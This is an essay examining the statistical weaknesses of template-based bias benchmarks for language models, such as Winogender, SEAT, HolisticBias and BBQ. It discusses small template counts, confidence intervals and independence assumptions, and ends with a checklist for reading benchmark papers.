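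*GLaM* (2021) calls it promising that Google's model was right on 70.8% of "he" sentences and 72.5% of "she" sentences. With 240 sentences of each kind, the difference is four sentences. Even if only 10% of the pairs had different outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 6 percentage points. The paper also reports 71.7% accuracy overall, compared with 64.2% for GPT-3. That comparison mainly measures skill at interpreting pronouns, since a model can improve on all sentences without becoming less biased.

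A better measure uses what Rudinger and colleagues call "gotcha" sentences, in which the correct answer goes against the occupation's majority gender. GLaM was as accurate on these as on the rest, which is more reassuring than equal accuracy for "he" and "she", although the test still covers only 120 templates. *LLaMA* (2023) gives accuracy for four sizes of Meta's model. Exactly half of the sentences with each pronoun are gotchas, so readers can also work out from the reported figures how much accuracy drops on them.

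| LLaMA model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on all sentences | Drop on gotchas, male pronouns (points) | Drop on gotchas, female pronouns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66.0% | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 64.7% | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 33 | 69.0% | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 65 | 77.5% | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The largest model is the most accurate but also has the largest drop for male pronouns. If the answers are independent, each drop has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The 17.5-point drop is therefore good evidence of bias, but the differences between model sizes could be due to chance. Gopher also did considerably worse on gotchas, and its developers concluded that it was still affected by gender and occupation bias. Both are sound uses of the test because they report a bias it detected.

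Rankings can also depend on the measure. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger models looked less biased on Winogender but more biased in a missing-word task. In *The Confidence Trap*, GPT-J-6B's confidence matched its accuracy on Winogender better than any other model's, but someone choosing a model by that overall figure would miss that its error was substantially higher for female pronouns.

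### SEAT and HolisticBias: what their p-values count

May and colleagues put words and names into simple sentences such as "This is Katie" and compared the models' numerical representations of them. One test measures whether sentences with men's names are closer to words for competence than sentences with women's names are. To get a p-value, they repeatedly split the sentences at random into two equal groups and counted how often the difference between the groups was at least as large as the one between the original groups.

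The test treats its 128 sentences as independent, although they contain only 16 names, eight for each gender, and each name appears in eight sentences. A safer version would move all of a name's sentences together, which leaves 12,870 ways to divide the names into two groups of eight.

The results fit this explanation. May and colleagues found that sentence tests gave more significant results than single-word tests, but usually smaller effects. For a simple model that averages word representations, the effect in the competence test fell from 1.62 to 0.79 standard deviations when names were put into sentences, but only the smaller effect remained significant after Holm's correction.

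They also found results that made little sense. BERT associated men with mathematics over the arts at p = 0.00001, but the same test with science in place of mathematics gave p = 0.14. For OpenAI's first GPT model, the p-values were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. They suggested that the sentence templates might be less neutral than intended, or that the similarity measure might be unsuitable.

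May and colleagues warned against treating the number of significant results or the average significant effect as an absolute measure of bias. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) nevertheless states that the effect size gives "the amount of bias". May and colleagues are partly responsible for this, because they describe a larger effect as a more severe bias once significance is taken into account. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports that SEAT gave erratic results when its templates had more context, and concludes that it is not an effective measure of bias in BERT.

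For HolisticBias, Smith and colleagues measured how unlikely sentences like "I love Deaf grandmothers" are under a model. For each pair of descriptions in a category, they tested whether sentences with one tend to be less likely than sentences with the other. Their "Likelihood Bias" is the percentage of pairs with a significant difference. For GPT-2 and the template "I love [PLURAL NOUN PHRASE]", it was 75% for descriptions of ability and 38% for nationality.

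This measure depends on sample size. Within one template, the sentences for a description differ mainly in their nouns, such as "grandmothers" or "veterans". Adding nouns would make more pairs significant and raise the bias score even if the model stayed the same. The size of the differences would be a better measure, especially if compared across templates. Smith and colleagues found that descriptions differed much more in sentences with "love", "like" or "hate" than in neutral ones, so the choice of templates matters. The limitations they list mostly concern missing descriptions, but they also invite other researchers to contribute templates.

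### BBQ and scores near zero

BBQ has 325 templates in eleven categories, with 50 each for race and gender and 25 for each of the others. Most stereotypes have at least two templates, to reduce the effect of a particular phrasing. Parrish and colleagues write that a score near zero reflects "just 25 templates in each category" and doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, or even less biased. They worried that researchers would treat it as proof anyway, and promised to warn against this in every release of the data.

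*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) nonetheless describes values near zero as indicating "low bias or neutral". That is risky. For example, if template-level scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for 25 templates is 4 points. A category score of zero would be compatible with a true average anywhere from about −8 to 8, and the range would be wider if templates about the same stereotype tend to have similar scores.

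*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses BBQ to compare a model before and after debiasing. To show that the method would work on other questions, the researchers would need to report how much the improvement varied by template.

### Successors of the Equity Evaluation Corpus

Extensions of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has eleven templates, have mainly added new fillers and languages. Algorithmic Bias Lab's *The Expanded Equity Corpus* provides code for adding names, racial or ethnic groups and gender-neutral pronouns to the original templates. It mentions no new templates, so the uncertainty from having only eleven remains.

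Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to translate the templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. Their test sets have 2,004 to 6,360 pairs for each language and type of bias. The sizes differ because of grammar and the number of words for each group, not because some test sets cover more situations. Like Vintar's 22 Slovenian patterns, the German and Spanish variants mostly adapt the same sentences to grammatical gender.

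Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found more bias in the other languages than in English. But if the eleven situations are unrepresentative, they are unrepresentative in all five languages, so the languages aren't five independent checks. The researchers recommend testing several paraphrases of each template in future work.

Their German test also has a problem that paraphrases can't solve, the unusual labels that Kohankhaki and colleagues studied. The test compares "the conversation with him" with "the conversation with the Turk", so a gap could come from mentioning any nationality at all.

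### What more templates would solve

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks, criticises benchmark authors for often leaving unclear what they are trying to measure. In HolisticBias, for example, Smith and colleagues define bias as any difference between groups and leave users to decide which differences are harmful. They also cite a survey of nearly 200 articles on gender bias in language processing, almost none of which clearly defined gender.

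Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that templates offer precise control but less varied language than people use. They also note that in WinoBias, another pronoun test, each of the 40 occupations accounts for 2.5% of the sentences, while teachers make up 6.9% of the corresponding US workforce. They add that newer models may have seen the sentences in training.

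Their own statistics show how little a nonsignificant result can mean. They compared the wording of WinoBias's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and for one measure of gendered language the effect was −0.73 standard deviations with p = 0.54. All the Mann–Whitney p-values in that comparison are 0.667 or 1.000, which are values the exact test gives with two observations per group. The observations were probably averages for WinoBias's two sentence types. With only two per group, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.33, however large the difference.

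*WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender, addresses faults in the original, such as treating "her" and "she" as equivalent even though models do worse on some grammatical forms. It also tries to separate biased answers from general inability to do the task. Adding more templates of the original kind would make the estimates more precise but would not fix these faults.

| Problem | Would more templates help? | What else could help |
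|---|---|---|
| One unusual template determines the average | Yes | Reporting the gap for each template |
| The test can't tell two models apart | Yes, if they differ in general | Comparing the models within each template |
| One team wrote all the sentences | Only if other people write the new ones | Sampling from texts by many writers |
| The model saw the sentences in training | Only if the new ones are unpublished | Keeping some templates private |
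| Few names or occupations represent a group | No | More names or occupations |
| It is unclear which harm the score measures | No | Defining the harm before writing the test |
| The score mixes bias with lack of skill | No | Comparing gotchas with other sentences |
| The sentences don't resemble real use | Only if the new ones do | Testing on real documents |

### Why researchers still use templates

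Templates make it easy to see what caused a failure. Smith and colleagues argue that a list of words lets researchers trace a problem to a particular term and check for other explanations, such as how common the term is. A chatbot they tested replied "I'm sorry to hear that" when a user mentioned being an autistic dad, which is easier to act on than an average score. In one BBQ template, a model chose an obese student as the one with the sloppy room 80.1% of the time and never chose the other student. Parrish and colleagues caution that this result rests on only 72 examples and should be combined with results from other templates about the same stereotype.

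Templates also save money and time. Smith and colleagues note that paying many people to write sentences is expensive and that the writers often misunderstand the instructions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that translating their templates took about four hours per language, after roughly a week of joint development.

These are good reasons to use templates, but not to use so few. BBQ has more than twelve times as many templates as HolisticBias but about an eighth as many items.

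### A benchmark that tested its own templates

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* tests how much its results depend on its templates, which are 48 photos, eight for each of six occupations. The researchers used an image editor to change only the face in each photo, making ten versions that differed in race and gender, for a total of 480 images.

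Models either compared two versions of a photo, for instance by choosing who seemed to earn more, or judged one person's salary or education from a single image. The researchers dropped each photo in turn to see whether the effect changed direction. They also resampled whole photos within each occupation to get 95% intervals. The table shows how many combinations of model and question passed each check.

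| Check | Comparing two faces (12 combinations) | Judging one face (8 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender effect keeps its direction without any one photo | 11 | 8 |
| Race effect keeps its direction without any one photo | 11 | 7 |
| Interval for the gender effect excludes zero | 11 | 1 |
| Interval for the race effect excludes zero | 10 | 4 |

The results held up well on both checks when models compared two faces. When models judged a single face, the gender effect never changed direction, but only one of eight intervals excluded zero.

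The researchers describe the single-face disparities as robust because the intervals for another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, all exclude zero. But a divergence is never negative, and random variation alone makes it positive, so these intervals would nearly always exclude zero even with no real disparity. In a separate check with repeated answers, the estimated divergence between races for salary was 0.017, close to the bottom of its interval (0.015 to 0.052). This suggests that resampling pushes the measure upwards. Shuffling the race and gender labels within each photo would show how large a divergence to expect by chance.

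In a third task, models recommended a salary from a photo and one of 50 short biographies. The standard errors allow for correlation within each combination of photo and biography, but not between biographies shown with the same photo, so they may be too small. Even so, across all occupations, the race effect was significant only for Llama (p < 0.001), not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47). No model had a significant overall gender effect. The researchers point out that effects in opposite directions in different occupations can cancel out.

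They also edited 12 of the photos with a second image editor. For three of six combinations of model and question, the two editors produced gender gaps in the same direction in only half of the occupations compared. Much of this disagreement could be noise, since each occupation had two photos. But if the choice of editor affects the gap, adding photos edited with the same software would not reveal that effect.

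### Reading a benchmark paper

1. Count the templates, and check how many there are for each category or stereotype. Ignore the number of generated sentences at first.
2. Read the templates themselves, and note who wrote them and what kind of text they represent.
3. Find out what the p-values or intervals treat as independent: sentences, names, templates or runs.
4. Look for the gap in each template, or at least how much it varies.
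5. Check whether the score could change because of skill, sample size or an unusual label rather than bias.
6. If the paper reports no bias, look for an interval narrow enough to rule out a gap that matters.
7. If it ranks models, look for an interval around the difference between them on the same templates.
8. Compare the conclusion with the limits that the benchmark's original authors stated.
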